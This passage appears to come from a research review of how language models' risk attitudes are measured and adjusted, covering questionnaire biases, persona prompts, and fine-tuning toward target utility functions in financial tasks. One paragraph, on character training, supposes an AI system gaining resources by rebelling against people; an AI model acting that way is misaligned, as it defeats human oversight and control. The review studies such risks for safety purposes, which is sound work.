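Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's attitude, b is the tendency to choose high or low numbers, and ε is noise. The sign k is +1 for an item where agreement indicates risk-taking and −1 for a reversed item, where agreement indicates caution. Suppose a respondent has a neutral attitude of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a b of 1, so she answers 4 to every item. A questionnaire without reversed items gives her a score of 4, which looks risk-seeking. If half the items are reversed, each 4 on a reversed item counts as a 2, and her score is 3.

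Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models five personality scales and 24 risk instruments, including questionnaires and choice tasks. When an instrument had few or no reversed items, models that scored high on one item also tended to score high on the others, which normally suggests a reliable test. When about half the items were reversed, that agreement dropped to around zero. Across all 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the agreement between items, compared with −0.41 for people.

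Choice tasks had the same problem when the risky option always had the same label. The bias was smaller in the ten proprietary models than in the 46 open ones, but still substantial in models such as GPT-5.4.

The drop to zero doesn't prove that models have no risk attitudes. Correlations between items depend on differences between respondents, so they would be close to zero if all 56 models had the same attitude, even if each model were perfectly consistent. The results do show that these instruments are poor at ranking models by risk attitude.

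### Self-descriptions and choices

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared self-reports with choices directly in *The Personality Illusion*. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires about personality and self-control, followed by behavioural tasks. In the risk task, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, given that good cards earn points and bad cards lose them. Across all the tasks, which also covered honesty, bias and flattery, only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction that researchers expect from people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

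General personality traits also predict particular behaviours poorly in people, so this was a hard test. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, made it easier by asking eleven models about their intentions in the card game itself. Stated intentions correlated with risk-taking at 0.22 when the questions and the game were in the same conversation and at 0.12 when they were in separate ones, although the drop was not statistically significant. For people, the usual correlation between intentions and behaviour is about 0.47. If the distributions are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.12 means that, of two runs, the one with the more cautious self-report would also have the more cautious play about 54% of the time.

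However, Kocielnik and colleagues calculated these correlations within each model, across runs with different temperatures, random seeds and system prompts. Such changes may alter a model's attitude very little, which would keep the correlations low even if its self-description were accurate on average. Models that describe themselves as cautious may therefore still play more cautiously than other models. But the results do suggest that a change in a model's self-description is a poor sign that its behaviour has changed. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by changing the internal activity of four small open models.

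Preferences other than risk attitudes show a similar gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) measured the weight models give to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Estimates from 15 standard instruments didn't consistently predict how the models played three games in which individual and group interests conflict. Estimates from one game were more useful for predicting play in another. If the same is true of risk, a simulation of the intended job will predict a model's risk-taking in that job better than a questionnaire will.

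### Certifying a model for another task

None of this evidence justifies approving a model for a job based on a questionnaire score. The score could reflect a habit of choosing high numbers or the character the model is playing, and even an accurate score would not show how much risk the model will take with a client's money. A better questionnaire may not solve the problem, since researchers already have more than 100 ways to measure people's risk attitudes and still get conflicting results, which *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* calls the "risk elicitation puzzle".

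A developer who wants to certify a portfolio agent should test it on portfolios. The test should cover the range of returns, risks and sums that the agent will handle, and present the options in different orders. The developer can then estimate the agent's risk aversion from its choices and compare it with the client's. Results from another job can help narrow down the candidates, as the triage ranking would have done for investing in Sun and colleagues' study, but they can't replace this test.

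## Instructions and personas

If an agent takes too much or too little risk for a client, the easiest correction is to add a sentence to the prompt. The sentence can be a plain instruction, such as "be cautious", or a persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a certain kind of person, such as a young investor with no savings. Prompts cost almost nothing, and most users have no other way to change a model's risk attitude because they can't access its weights.

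A prompt that sets a model's risk tolerance can be judged by three standards. The lowest is that the model's risk-taking shifts in the requested direction. The next, which a firm with several kinds of client needs, is that the model takes less risk for a cautious client than for a balanced one, and less for a balanced client than for a bold one. The highest is calibration, meaning that the model shows the exact level of risk aversion requested.

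Holt and Laury's ten choices show how much these standards differ. A risk-neutral chooser takes the safe option four times, so a model that takes it five, seven or nine times counts as "cautious". A model with a CRRA coefficient of 0.5 takes it six times. Six safe choices imply that the model values an even chance of $50 or $150 at about $91 to $95, while a "cautious" model could value it anywhere from just over $50 to $98.

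Three clients with risk-aversion coefficients of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 would make five, six and seven safe choices, respectively. An agent that makes seven, eight and nine on their behalf ranks the clients correctly but takes too little risk for all three.

### Bold and cautious instructions

Prompts usually shift a model's risk preferences in the intended direction. Wang and colleagues gave the 13-question Grable and Lytton scale to six small open models under neutral, aggressive and cautious prompts. They wrote five versions of each prompt to average out the effects of wording, and averaged the scores over 20 runs. Scores can range from 13 to 47.

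| Model | Neutral prompt | Aggressive prompt | Cautious prompt | Aggressive minus cautious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.72 | 44.60 | 15.92 | 28.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.64 | 42.15 | 14.69 | 27.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 26.92 | 38.16 | 17.92 | 20.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.92 | 31.40 | 21.48 | 9.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 27.76 | 31.16 | 21.36 | 9.80 |
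| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.84 | 33.32 | 24.96 | 8.36 |

Every model's score moved in the direction the prompt called for, under both prompts. The two instruction-tuned models' scores moved the most, by more than 27 of the 34 points available, while those of the mathematical model and the distilled reasoning model moved about as little as the base version of Llama's.

The instruction-tuned models also scored near the ends of the scale. A score of 14.69 means choosing the least risky answer to nearly every question, and few people who ask for caution want that. The prompts mostly pushed the models toward one extreme or the other instead of adjusting their risk preferences by degrees, and Wang and colleagues describe the adjustment as qualitative rather than quantitative.

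A questionnaire is an easy test of whether a model follows an instruction about risk, because the model only has to connect the instruction to questions that are also about risk. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models' stated intentions poorly predicted how they then played a card game, so a large shift in questionnaire scores may correspond to a much smaller shift in decisions.

### Describing the investor

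Personas can also produce risk tolerance scores in the right order. After measuring the default profiles of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, Cho and colleagues repeated Charles Schwab's questionnaire with a first line that assigned a persona, such as "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual." Other versions gave the investor's age, wealth or experience without mentioning risk. Each model answered 100 times per persona. The table shows the average scores for some of the personas.

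| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual investor (default) | 24.68 | 20.00 | 19.68 |
| Risk-averse | 11.42 | 9.70 | 8.95 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.73 | 17.90 | 21.83 |
| Risk-seeking | 38.96 | 34.00 | 38.53 |
| In their 20s | 29.86 | 24.09 | 23.33 |
| In their 50s | 19.87 | 21.05 | 15.20 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.18 | 8.05 | 7.13 |
| Average wealth | 19.20 | 17.00 | 18.51 |
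| Above-average wealth | 29.56 | 31.00 | 30.81 |
| No investing experience | 9.64 | 9.00 | 5.15 |
| Professional experience | 26.78 | 26.04 | 24.09 |

All three models ranked the risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking investors in the right order, with wide gaps between their scores. Cho and colleagues reason that if persona prompts are effective, models can give accurate advice that matches an investor's preferences. But the study has no real investors or numerical targets, so it can't show whether 9.70 is the right score for a risk-averse person, or whether Gemini's 34.00 or GPT-4o's 38.96 is closer to what a risk seeker wants.

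The risk-neutral persona comes closest to a numerical target, since it corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of zero. One of Schwab's questions asks which combination of risk and return the investor would accept. A risk-neutral investor should pick the one with the highest return, however risky, and so should score well above the middle. All three models scored near the middle with this persona, probably because "neutral" means something like "average" in everyday language. GPT-4o and Gemini scored lower as risk-neutral investors than by default.

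The personas also changed some models' investment time horizons, which the prompt didn't mention. When the persona switched from risk-averse to risk-seeking, GPT-4o's time horizon score rose from 12.31 to 17.78, Gemini's fell from 18 to 10, and Llama's hardly changed. Schwab treats a longer horizon as a reason to take more risk, so Gemini's shorter horizon would partly offset the effect of the risk-seeking prompt.

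All three models gave a lower score to an investor with no experience than to one described as risk-averse. This is partly because two of the five risk questions are about the investor's knowledge and past holdings. Wealth also had a large effect, although a poor investor may be as willing to take risks as a rich one and only less able to afford the losses. The average-wealth persona scored lower than the default in all three models. The models' default investor may be richer than average, or the difference may come from the wording, since the wealth prompts use "individual" and the default prompt uses "individual investor".

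### Telling neighbouring profiles apart

GPT-4o separated risk-neutral from risk-seeking investors by 17 points on the questionnaire, but it barely separated them when it picked stocks in *AlphaAgents*, a study by Zhao, Garber and colleagues (2025) at the asset manager BlackRock. In the study, one GPT-4o agent read company filings, another read financial news, and a third analysed prices and volatility. Their instructions stated the investor's risk tolerance, and they debated each of 15 technology stocks until they agreed to buy or sell.

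The cautious instruction changed the output. In one example, the agent analysing prices recommended that a risk-averse investor sell a stock because of its volatility, and that a risk-neutral investor buy it because of its momentum. But the outputs for risk-seeking and risk-neutral investors were almost indistinguishable, and Zhao and colleagues dropped the risk-seeking profile from their evaluation. They see this similarity as a limit on how well prompts can separate neighbouring profiles.

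Limiting the agents to buying or selling may be partly responsible. If they always buy at least as readily for a bolder investor, a stock can produce only four patterns: nobody buys, only the risk seeker buys, everyone but the risk-averse investor buys, or everybody buys. Only the second pattern separates a risk seeker from a risk-neutral investor, and it requires a volatile stock whose expected return is slightly too low for the risk-neutral investor. The sample may have contained few such stocks. For example, the agents agreed to sell the software company Zscaler for a risk-neutral investor, citing its losses and insider share sales. A risk seeker who shared their forecast might well have sold it too.

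The result shows that three profiles with clearly different questionnaire scores can lead to only two different sets of recommendations, though it doesn't prove that GPT-4o ignored the instruction. A client who chose the riskiest of three products would then get the middle one.

### Inferring a level from examples

A developer can also show a model the target attitude instead of describing it, by putting solved examples in the prompt for the model to follow. This is called in-context learning. Wang and colleagues used a target utility function to choose between pairs of lotteries, put up to 40 of these choices in the prompt, and measured how often the model matched the function's choices on new pairs.

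Adding examples did not improve accuracy, and changing the prompting strategy or the model made no difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing a model's risk preference is harder than changing its personality, which earlier studies had done with prompts. Their questionnaire results suggest a narrower conclusion, since aggressive and cautious prompts had greatly changed the same models' scores. Those prompts only had to move the models in the right direction, while matching a utility function requires the right level of risk tolerance.

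The examples may also have contained less information about the level than their number suggests. One sample question in the study offers the following options:

- A: an even chance of $100 or $200
- B: a 60% chance of $120 and a 40% chance of $140

Option A's expected value is $150 and option B's is $128. With a CRRA coefficient of 2, A is worth $133.33 and B $127.27, so the target would choose A. With a coefficient of 3, A is worth $126.49 and B $126.92, so the target would choose B. The two options are equally good at a coefficient of about 2.9, so apart from some randomness in the target's choices, an answer of A shows only that the coefficient is below that. It can't distinguish between coefficients of 0.71 and 1, which two of the study's targets had.

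Holt and Laury's list locates a person's risk-aversion coefficient with ten questions because its crossover points are close together and cover the range where most people fall. Randomly generated lotteries are less efficient, but 40 of them should still narrow the coefficient down somewhat. The models did not improve at all, which suggests that they made little use of the lotteries.

Learning from examples also combines two tasks, inferring the target's risk attitude and applying it to new lotteries. Stating the utility function in the prompt removes the first task, but the second still involves arithmetic that small models do badly without writing it out. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model would fail if the prompt gave the risk attitude as a number and let the model write out its calculations.

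The sample question also shows why a verbal instruction can't replace a numerical coefficient. Choosers with coefficients of 2 and 3 are both clearly risk averse but choose different options, so an instruction to "be risk averse" is compatible with either answer.

### Personas in harder tasks

The effect of a persona can disappear when the task becomes more complicated. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and OLMo 2 7B Instruct with 400 invented people, half men and half women, aged 20 to 60. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote a short biography of each person. For example, Hassan is a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who wins hackathons, hikes in the desert and is interested in day trading.

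The models did three tasks for every persona. They first classified the person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Then they played the person and divided $10 between an S&P 500 index fund and a Treasury note, given the past returns of both. Finally, still in character, they compared lotteries with lists of sure amounts, and Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers.

| Task | Llama 3, men | Llama 3, women | OLMo 2, men | OLMo 2, women |
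| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Invested in stocks, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Value exponent for gains | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |

The gap between men and women was very large in the first task, moderate in the second and absent in the third. Differences between age groups followed a similar pattern. Llama 3 classified 54% of people in their twenties and 72% of those in their fifties as risk-averse, and invested $6.51 for the younger group and $4.31 for the older one. In the lotteries, the exponents for the two groups were nearly equal, at 1.222 and 1.215.

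Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to use a persona in complex economic decisions. The design of the lottery task offers another possible explanation. The prompt stated each lottery's expected value, so a model could compare every sure amount with that number without using the persona. This would produce an exponent of almost exactly 1, like OLMo's.

The lists of sure amounts were also coarse. One lottery paid $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise, and its list had no amount between $125.99 and $141.42. Anyone with a CRRA coefficient between about −1.4 and 0.6 has a certainty equivalent in that gap and would make the same choices throughout the list. Modest differences between personas could therefore easily go unnoticed.

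In the version published that November, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) propose the Risk Disparity Score, which assesses whether a model's answers are appropriately risk-averse for each persona. They again find that models make reasonable decisions in simple settings and worse ones in complex tasks. They also tried to improve the models with in-context learning and a form of fine-tuning, and report that the fine-tuning helped with the parameters related to losses. Any score of this kind depends on what its designers consider appropriate. The people in the biographies don't exist, so they have no true risk tolerance to compare the answers with, and a benchmark based on gender and age would reward a model for assuming that every woman has the risk tolerance of an average woman.

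### Realism and stereotype

Liu and colleagues treat the gender gap in the first two tasks as a sign of economic rationality, because research on people also finds that women are more risk averse on average. That research supports the direction of the gap in the models' answers but not its size. If risk attitudes in each group were normally distributed with the same spread, the shares that both models classified as risk-averse would imply a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations between men and women, which is larger than the difference in their heights.

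The biographies may account for some of the gap. The experiment didn't compare biographies that differed only in gender, so if Qwen gave more of the men an interest in day trading, the models could have been responding to that interest. Zeng and colleagues' results are easier to interpret in this respect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher on a risk-taking scale when playing a man than when playing a woman. By contrast, Corazzini and colleagues found that playing "Joseph" lowered Qwen2.5-32B's loss aversion as much as playing "Kelly" did, so the character's gender made no difference there.

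Personality prompts have similar side effects. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) raised and lowered the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) with prompts that described a character using adjectives of varying intensity. They then asked each model what sure amount it would accept in place of each of 56 gambles, over 15 runs, and fitted prospect theory to the results.

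Without a persona, most of the larger models were close to risk neutral. Personas with more openness made GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet take more risk with gains, as more open people tend to, with rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.41 between openness and the value exponent. They made Gemini 1.5 Pro (−0.33) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (−0.51) take less risk, and had no clear effect on GPT-4o mini, GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku. A developer who moves a persona prompt from GPT-4o to Gemini could therefore reverse its effect on risk-taking.

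Setting a model's openness gave limited control over its risk preferences, even when the two were correlated in the right direction. Claude 3 Sonnet went from risk averse at low openness to risk seeking at high openness, but GPT-4o did not become risk seeking over gains at any level. GPT-4 Turbo responded to openness as people do within the lower settings and within the higher ones, but not across the whole range. Hartley and colleagues think this may be because the adjectives change between the two groups, for example from "socially conservative" to "socially progressive". If so, the choice of adjective affected the model's risk preferences more than the adjective's intensity did.

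The other four traits had no significant effect on how GPT-4o valued gains or losses, although several of them are related to risk-taking in people. The openness effect may partly reflect the character's intelligence, because psychologists often count intellect as part of openness and the study's adjectives include "intelligent" and "unintelligent". A model playing an unintelligent character may give worse answers about gambles, which would appear in the fitted formula as a change in risk attitude.

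The model's intended use partly determines whether such shifts are realistic or stereotyped. A researcher who simulates a population wants the groups to differ as much as real groups do, and the people within each group to vary too. A model that simulates nearly all women as risk-averse misses the variation among women, even if it gets the direction of the average difference between women and men right.

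An agent that acts for one person has less reason to use such averages. Hartley and colleagues cite an estimate that openness accounts for 22% of the variation in people's risk propensity, which makes it an unusually good predictor. But guessing each person's risk attitude from their openness would produce errors only about 12% smaller than guessing the average for everyone. What the client has said about her own risk tolerance will usually be more informative, and should take precedence over anything the model infers from her age, gender or temperament.

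Developers can test for this by giving a model pairs of clients who have the same stated risk tolerance, finances and goals but differ in one irrelevant detail. Any consistent difference in the model's decisions is then one the clients didn't ask for. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) reports such a difference in risk assessment, where GPT-4o gave higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles.

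### Newer models and numerical targets

All of these experiments used models from 2024 or early 2025, and those that tested the level directly used models with only seven or eight billion parameters. Prompts may work much better with current models. In Wang and colleagues' questionnaire, instruction tuning made models respond much more to prompts, and developers have since made their models better at following instructions.

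Reasoning models are another reason for optimism. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, widely used ones such as GPT-5.1 followed expected value closely. A model that can reliably calculate expected value can probably also calculate expected utility if the prompt gives it the formula and a coefficient. Wang and colleagues had less success with reasoning models, which sometimes gave separate recommendations for different scenarios or failed to reach a final answer. But their comparison of prompts included only one reasoning model, a small one trained on a larger model's answers.

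*When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* tests eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on investment decisions and finds that they can identify the rational choice and still make a different one. Context can also override a model's general attitude to risk, as it did when Mikaelson and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to manage a pension fund. An instruction that works for lotteries might therefore have to overcome extra caution in an investment task.

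Researchers could test calibration by giving a model several CRRA coefficients and comparing its certainty equivalents for lotteries with the correct ones. Repeating the test with phrases that users use, such as "slightly cautious" and "very cautious", would show what level of risk aversion the model assigns to each. Repeating it with portfolios instead of lotteries would show whether the model still applies the coefficient.

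Portfolios would remain harder even for a model that calculates perfectly, because real investments don't come with stated odds. Under a standard formula for an investor with constant relative risk aversion, the share of wealth to hold in stocks is

share = (expected return on stocks − return on cash) / (CRRA coefficient × variance of stock returns)

An investor with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 should hold about 77% in stocks if she expects them to beat cash by 5 percentage points a year, but only about 46% if she expects 3, assuming stock returns have a standard deviation of 18% a year. Two agents could therefore apply the same instruction correctly and hold very different portfolios because they disagree about the market.

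## Fine-tuning a model to a target risk preference

Solved examples in the prompt did not teach small models a particular level of risk aversion. Fine-tuning the same models on the same kind of examples worked much better. It also means that prompts no longer need an instruction about risk, because the preference becomes part of the model's weights. Some fine-tuned models match a target closely on lotteries that were not in their training data. There is much less evidence that they would handle a client's savings the way the client wants.

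### From a utility function to training data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the six small open models whose default choices they had measured. Their recipe has five steps.

1. Choose a utility function for the principal. A firm would estimate it from a survey of the client, but Wang and colleagues took standard functions from economics.
2. Generate pairs of lotteries, as when they measured the default choices. Each lottery has a random average payoff, a 20% to 80% chance of the higher payoff, and a lower payoff of at most 80% of the average. These three numbers determine the higher payoff.
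3. Label each pair with the choice that the utility function implies.
4. Train the model to answer with that label, a single letter.
5. Test it on new pairs.

For example, one lottery might offer an even chance of $250 or $750, and the other an 80% chance of $500 and a 20% chance of $350. The first has the higher average, $500 against $470. A principal with a CRRA coefficient of 1 values the first at $433 and the second at $466, so the label is the second lottery.

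The labels are partly random, with mistakes more likely when the two options have similar expected utilities. Even a chooser that knew the target function exactly would therefore disagree with some labels, which limits the accuracy a model can reach.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

Wang and colleagues compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the labelled answer. If y is the label and P(y) the probability that the model gives it, the loss for one pair is

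SFT loss = −log P(y)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on the labelled answer and the rejected one together. It raises the odds of the first over the second, relative to the odds before training:

DPO loss = −log S(b[log(P(y)/P(ȳ)) − log(P₀(y)/P₀(ȳ))]), where S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here ȳ is the rejected answer, P₀ is the model before training, and b sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in the odds. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs.

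When the answers are single letters, the log-odds equal the correct letter's logit minus the wrong letter's. If this gap is g, with value g₀ before training, then ignoring other tokens, the loss is log(1 + exp(−g)) for supervised fine-tuning and log(1 + exp(−b(g − g₀))) for DPO. If the untrained model favours the correct letter by 3 on one pair and the wrong letter by 2 on another, the supervised losses are 0.05 and 2.13, so training acts almost entirely on the second pair. Under DPO, both losses start at 0.69, and training initially pushes equally on both pairs.

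### Results for six targets

Three of the six targets are CRRA functions, one of them strongly risk seeking. Two others have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which means the chooser gives up the same dollar amount to avoid a given gamble however rich she is. The last is a prospect theory function that treats payoffs below $500 as losses. The table shows what a chooser with each target function would pay for an even chance of $250 or $750, and how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the labels on new pairs. Wang and colleagues divide payoffs by 250 before applying the CARA functions, and the dollar values in the table account for this scaling.

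| Target | Value of an even chance of $250 or $750 | Supervised | DPO | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRRA, coefficient 1 | $433 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| CRRA, coefficient 0.71 | $452 | 83.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| CRRA, coefficient −5 | $668 | 92.3% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| CARA, coefficient 0.1 | $488 | 73.0% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| CARA, coefficient 2 | $334 | 68.0% | 90.9% | 98.6% |
| Prospect theory | $442 | 85.2% | 92.6% | 94.7% |

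DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target, but the comparison may not be entirely fair to the supervised method. Wang and colleagues describe the preferred answer in the DPO data as the option with the higher utility, so those labels may have lacked the random mistakes in the supervised data. Some supervised runs also look unfinished. The base version of Llama matched the milder CARA target on only 60.4% of pairs, and a higher learning rate or more training might have helped.

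### How much a simple rule would match

Guessing, which would score 50%, is a weak baseline for judging a score above 90%. If a target nearly always chooses the riskier option, a model can score well by doing the same. Wang and colleagues don't report how often their targets choose the riskier option, but their method for generating lotteries allows a rough estimate. When the two options' averages can differ, the target with a coefficient of 1 chooses the higher-variance option in about 60% of pairs, while the risk-seeking target does so in nearly 90%.

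Slightly better rules come even closer to the targets. The matches in this table are also rough estimates from the recipe. The last column gives the range of DPO scores across the six models.

| Target | Simple rule | Estimated match | DPO scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CRRA, coefficient 1 | Higher average | 80% | 85–92% |
| CRRA, coefficient 0.71 | Higher average | 85% | 86–94% |
| CRRA, coefficient −5 | Larger top prize | 97% | 94–98% |
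| CARA, coefficient 0.1 | Higher average | 95% | 88–96% |
| CARA, coefficient 2 | Better worst payoff | 90% | 86–92% |
| Prospect theory | Higher average | 90% | 85–93% |

The best evidence that training taught the models to trade off risk and return comes from the target with a coefficient of 1. Every DPO-trained model did better on that target than a rule that ignores risk and always picks the option with the higher average return. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with supervised training barely beat that rule, at 83.4%. On the milder CARA target, most of the trained models matched the labels less often than the rule did.

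Accuracy is also a weak measure of how risk-averse the trained model is. Choosers with coefficients of 0.71 and 1 would agree on about 96% of these pairs, so a model trained toward 1 could have ended up at 0.71 and still scored over 90%. Fitting a coefficient to the trained model's choices would have measured its risk aversion. Wang and colleagues did this for the untrained models, but they report only accuracy for the trained one.

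### Training on the strength of a preference

Buchanan and Foster used a method that gives the model more information about the level. A label shows which option the target prefers, while their training data also show by how much. For each pair of portfolios they calculated the logit gap that the target would produce, using the same formula as in their measurements, and trained the model to reproduce it:

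loss = average of [g − κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)]²

Here g is the model's logit gap between the two portfolios and β* is the target. In the earlier example, the first portfolio has an 8% expected return and a 10% standard deviation, and the second has 14% and 35%. If κ is 1, a target of 0.0045 makes the second portfolio better by 0.34, so the model should choose the first 41% of the time. A target of 0.0001 makes the second better by 5.87, so the model should choose the first 0.3% of the time. The label would be the same for both targets, because the second portfolio is better under each.

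The full loss also penalises shortcuts. For example, it penalises the model if identical portfolios get different logits, if reversing the order of the options doesn't reverse the logit gap, or if adding a third portfolio that is worse than both changes the odds between the original two.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two targets and then estimated β from pairs that they had not used in training.

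| Target | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval implied by the standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 0.000081 to 0.000093 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 0.004527 to 0.004593 |

The paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but the intervals calculated from its standard errors exclude both. The misses are still tiny in practice. In the choice between the two portfolios above, they change the relative value of the options by about 0.02 and 0.08 percentage points of return. Using the untrained model's β of 0.009 instead of the higher target would change it by almost 6 points.

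The intervals are so narrow because the standard errors reflect only how far the logits depart from the formula, not sampling noise, and training had made that distance very small.

Training also made the models less sensitive to how options were presented. The trained models chose between identical portfolios almost evenly. Adding a useless third option had shifted choices by the equivalent of 4.2 points of return before training, and this effect fell to about 0.6 points for the higher target and 0.1 for the lower. However, cycles became more common after training toward the higher target, appearing in five of 120 sets of three comparisons (about 4%), compared with under 1% before.

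This is the best demonstration so far that training can set a model's level of risk aversion, but it covers only one small model and two targets. Both targets were less risk averse than the untrained model. On the rough conversion to relative risk aversion, training lowered it from about 1.8 to 0.9 for one target and 0.02 for the other. The experiment didn't test whether training can make a model more cautious than its default, which many clients will want. Buchanan and Foster also report the effects of rewording only for untrained models, and this model's β was especially sensitive to rewording before training. A trained model that hits 0.0045 with the original wording could therefore miss it badly with another.

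### Training without lotteries

Liu and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B to act according to personas by training them on statements about risk instead of lotteries. They labelled each persona with the same classification question as before. For each one, they picked a statement that fitted the label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles", and one that didn't. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer the fitting statement when playing that persona.

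The models were tested on new personas with explicit attitudes to gains and losses, and their loss aversion (λ) was estimated by fitting prospect theory to their answers about gambles. Before training, Llama's λ was 0.42 for people described as risk-seeking and 0.32 for people described as risk-averse, when the risk-averse group should have had the higher value. After training, it was 0.16 for the risk-seeking group and 0.55 for the risk-averse group. OLMo's λ was 1.03 for both groups before training, and afterwards it was 0.98 for the risk-seeking group and 1.09 for the risk-averse group. Scores on a general knowledge test did not change.

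The training therefore carried over from statements to gambles and put the personas in the right order. But λ remained far from human levels, and was below 1 even for Llama's risk-averse personas. The exponent for gains hardly changed in either model, so Liu and colleagues limit their conclusion to losses in the published version.

The labels are a more serious problem because they come from the task in which both models greatly exaggerated the gap between men and women. Training on them would teach a model to act on a stereotype. A developer who used this method for real clients would need each client's own risk tolerance as the label.

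### More options and other questionnaires

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their DPO-trained models kept the target preference in other tasks. The easiest change was from two lotteries at a time to four. With four, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the target with a coefficient of 1 on 77.8% of questions, where the ceiling was 86.2% and guessing would score 25%. The gap to the ceiling was about 8 points, up from about 2 with two lotteries.

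Training changed the models' questionnaire scores less than their lottery choices. On the Grable and Lytton scale, training toward the risk-seeking target raised the six models' scores by 2.6 to 5.4 points, while training toward a coefficient of 1 lowered them by 0.3 to 1.6 points. By comparison, prompting Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be aggressive had raised its score by more than 16 points. A model can therefore learn to choose risky lotteries and still score as fairly ordinary on a risk-tolerance questionnaire.

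The small drops are also hard to interpret without knowing where each model started. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an estimated coefficient of 3.53 before training. If that estimate was right, training toward a target of 1 should have made the model less cautious, yet its questionnaire score fell slightly.

Wang and colleagues gave the DOSPERT questionnaire to Qwen2.5-7B and to three versions they had trained on CRRA targets. The risk-seeking version reported the most willingness to take financial risks, but answers about health, recreation, ethics and social life differed much less. That may be what a client wants, since asking for a bold portfolio doesn't mean asking for an agent that is also more tolerant of health risks. The limited effect is a problem only for a developer who hopes that training on lotteries will produce a general attitude to risk.

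The risk-seeking version also rated the same activities as less risky. Because its willingness ratings rose while its risk ratings fell, the model had not simply learned to choose high numbers. But a utility function describes how someone values outcomes, so changing it should not change how dangerous an activity seems. An agent that understates the danger of an investment could mislead a client who wants to take risks knowingly.

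### Larger stakes and unfamiliar formats

More recent experiments are much harder tests of transfer. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used two sizes each of Qwen and Gemma, from 9 to 31 billion parameters. Its aim was safety, since an AI system that is risk averse about its own resources might choose a modest payment for cooperating with people over a small chance of gaining much more by rebelling.

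The target is a CARA utility function with a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth $38. The researchers wrote descriptions of a character with this attitude, including the formula and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of the model with the description in its prompt acted as the teacher. Another copy, without the description, answered open-ended questions about decisions, and training moved its token probabilities toward the teacher's. None of the training questions offered a choice between two options with numerical odds.

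Dhoot and colleagues compared character training with supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked answers and DPO on 600 pairs of answers, both in the format of the main test. They then changed the format, for instance by replacing numbers with words, requiring a tool call, or asking the model to divide a budget. Averaged over four such changes, the best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the choice that fits the target risk preference 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on the test's format. On Gemma, the versions trained on the test's format did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

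Some failures show how narrow the learning can be. Models trained on menus often answered in the style of their training examples when they had no menu to choose from, and put the whole budget into the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model was instead too cautious on every question close to the target's point of indifference. It answered without calculating, and had learned to be risk averse but not to the right degree.

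Dhoot and colleagues also tested decisions about GPU hours, lives and a user's money. Character training carried over strongly to GPU hours in the Gemma models but more weakly to lives and the user's money. The weaker transfer matters little for their purpose, since the description concerns resources under the model's own control, but it matters for a financial agent, which handles the user's money.

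A model can do well at larger stakes without having learned the right degree of risk aversion. According to Dhoot and colleagues, earlier work by Zhang and colleagues found that supervised training on small stakes carried over partially to enormous ones. But a CARA chooser with a coefficient of 0.01 values an even chance of $1 million or nothing at only $69, a risk tolerance hardly any client has. With tens of thousands of dollars at stake, its choices depend almost entirely on which option has the smaller chance of the worst loss, so a model can match most of them by following that rule.

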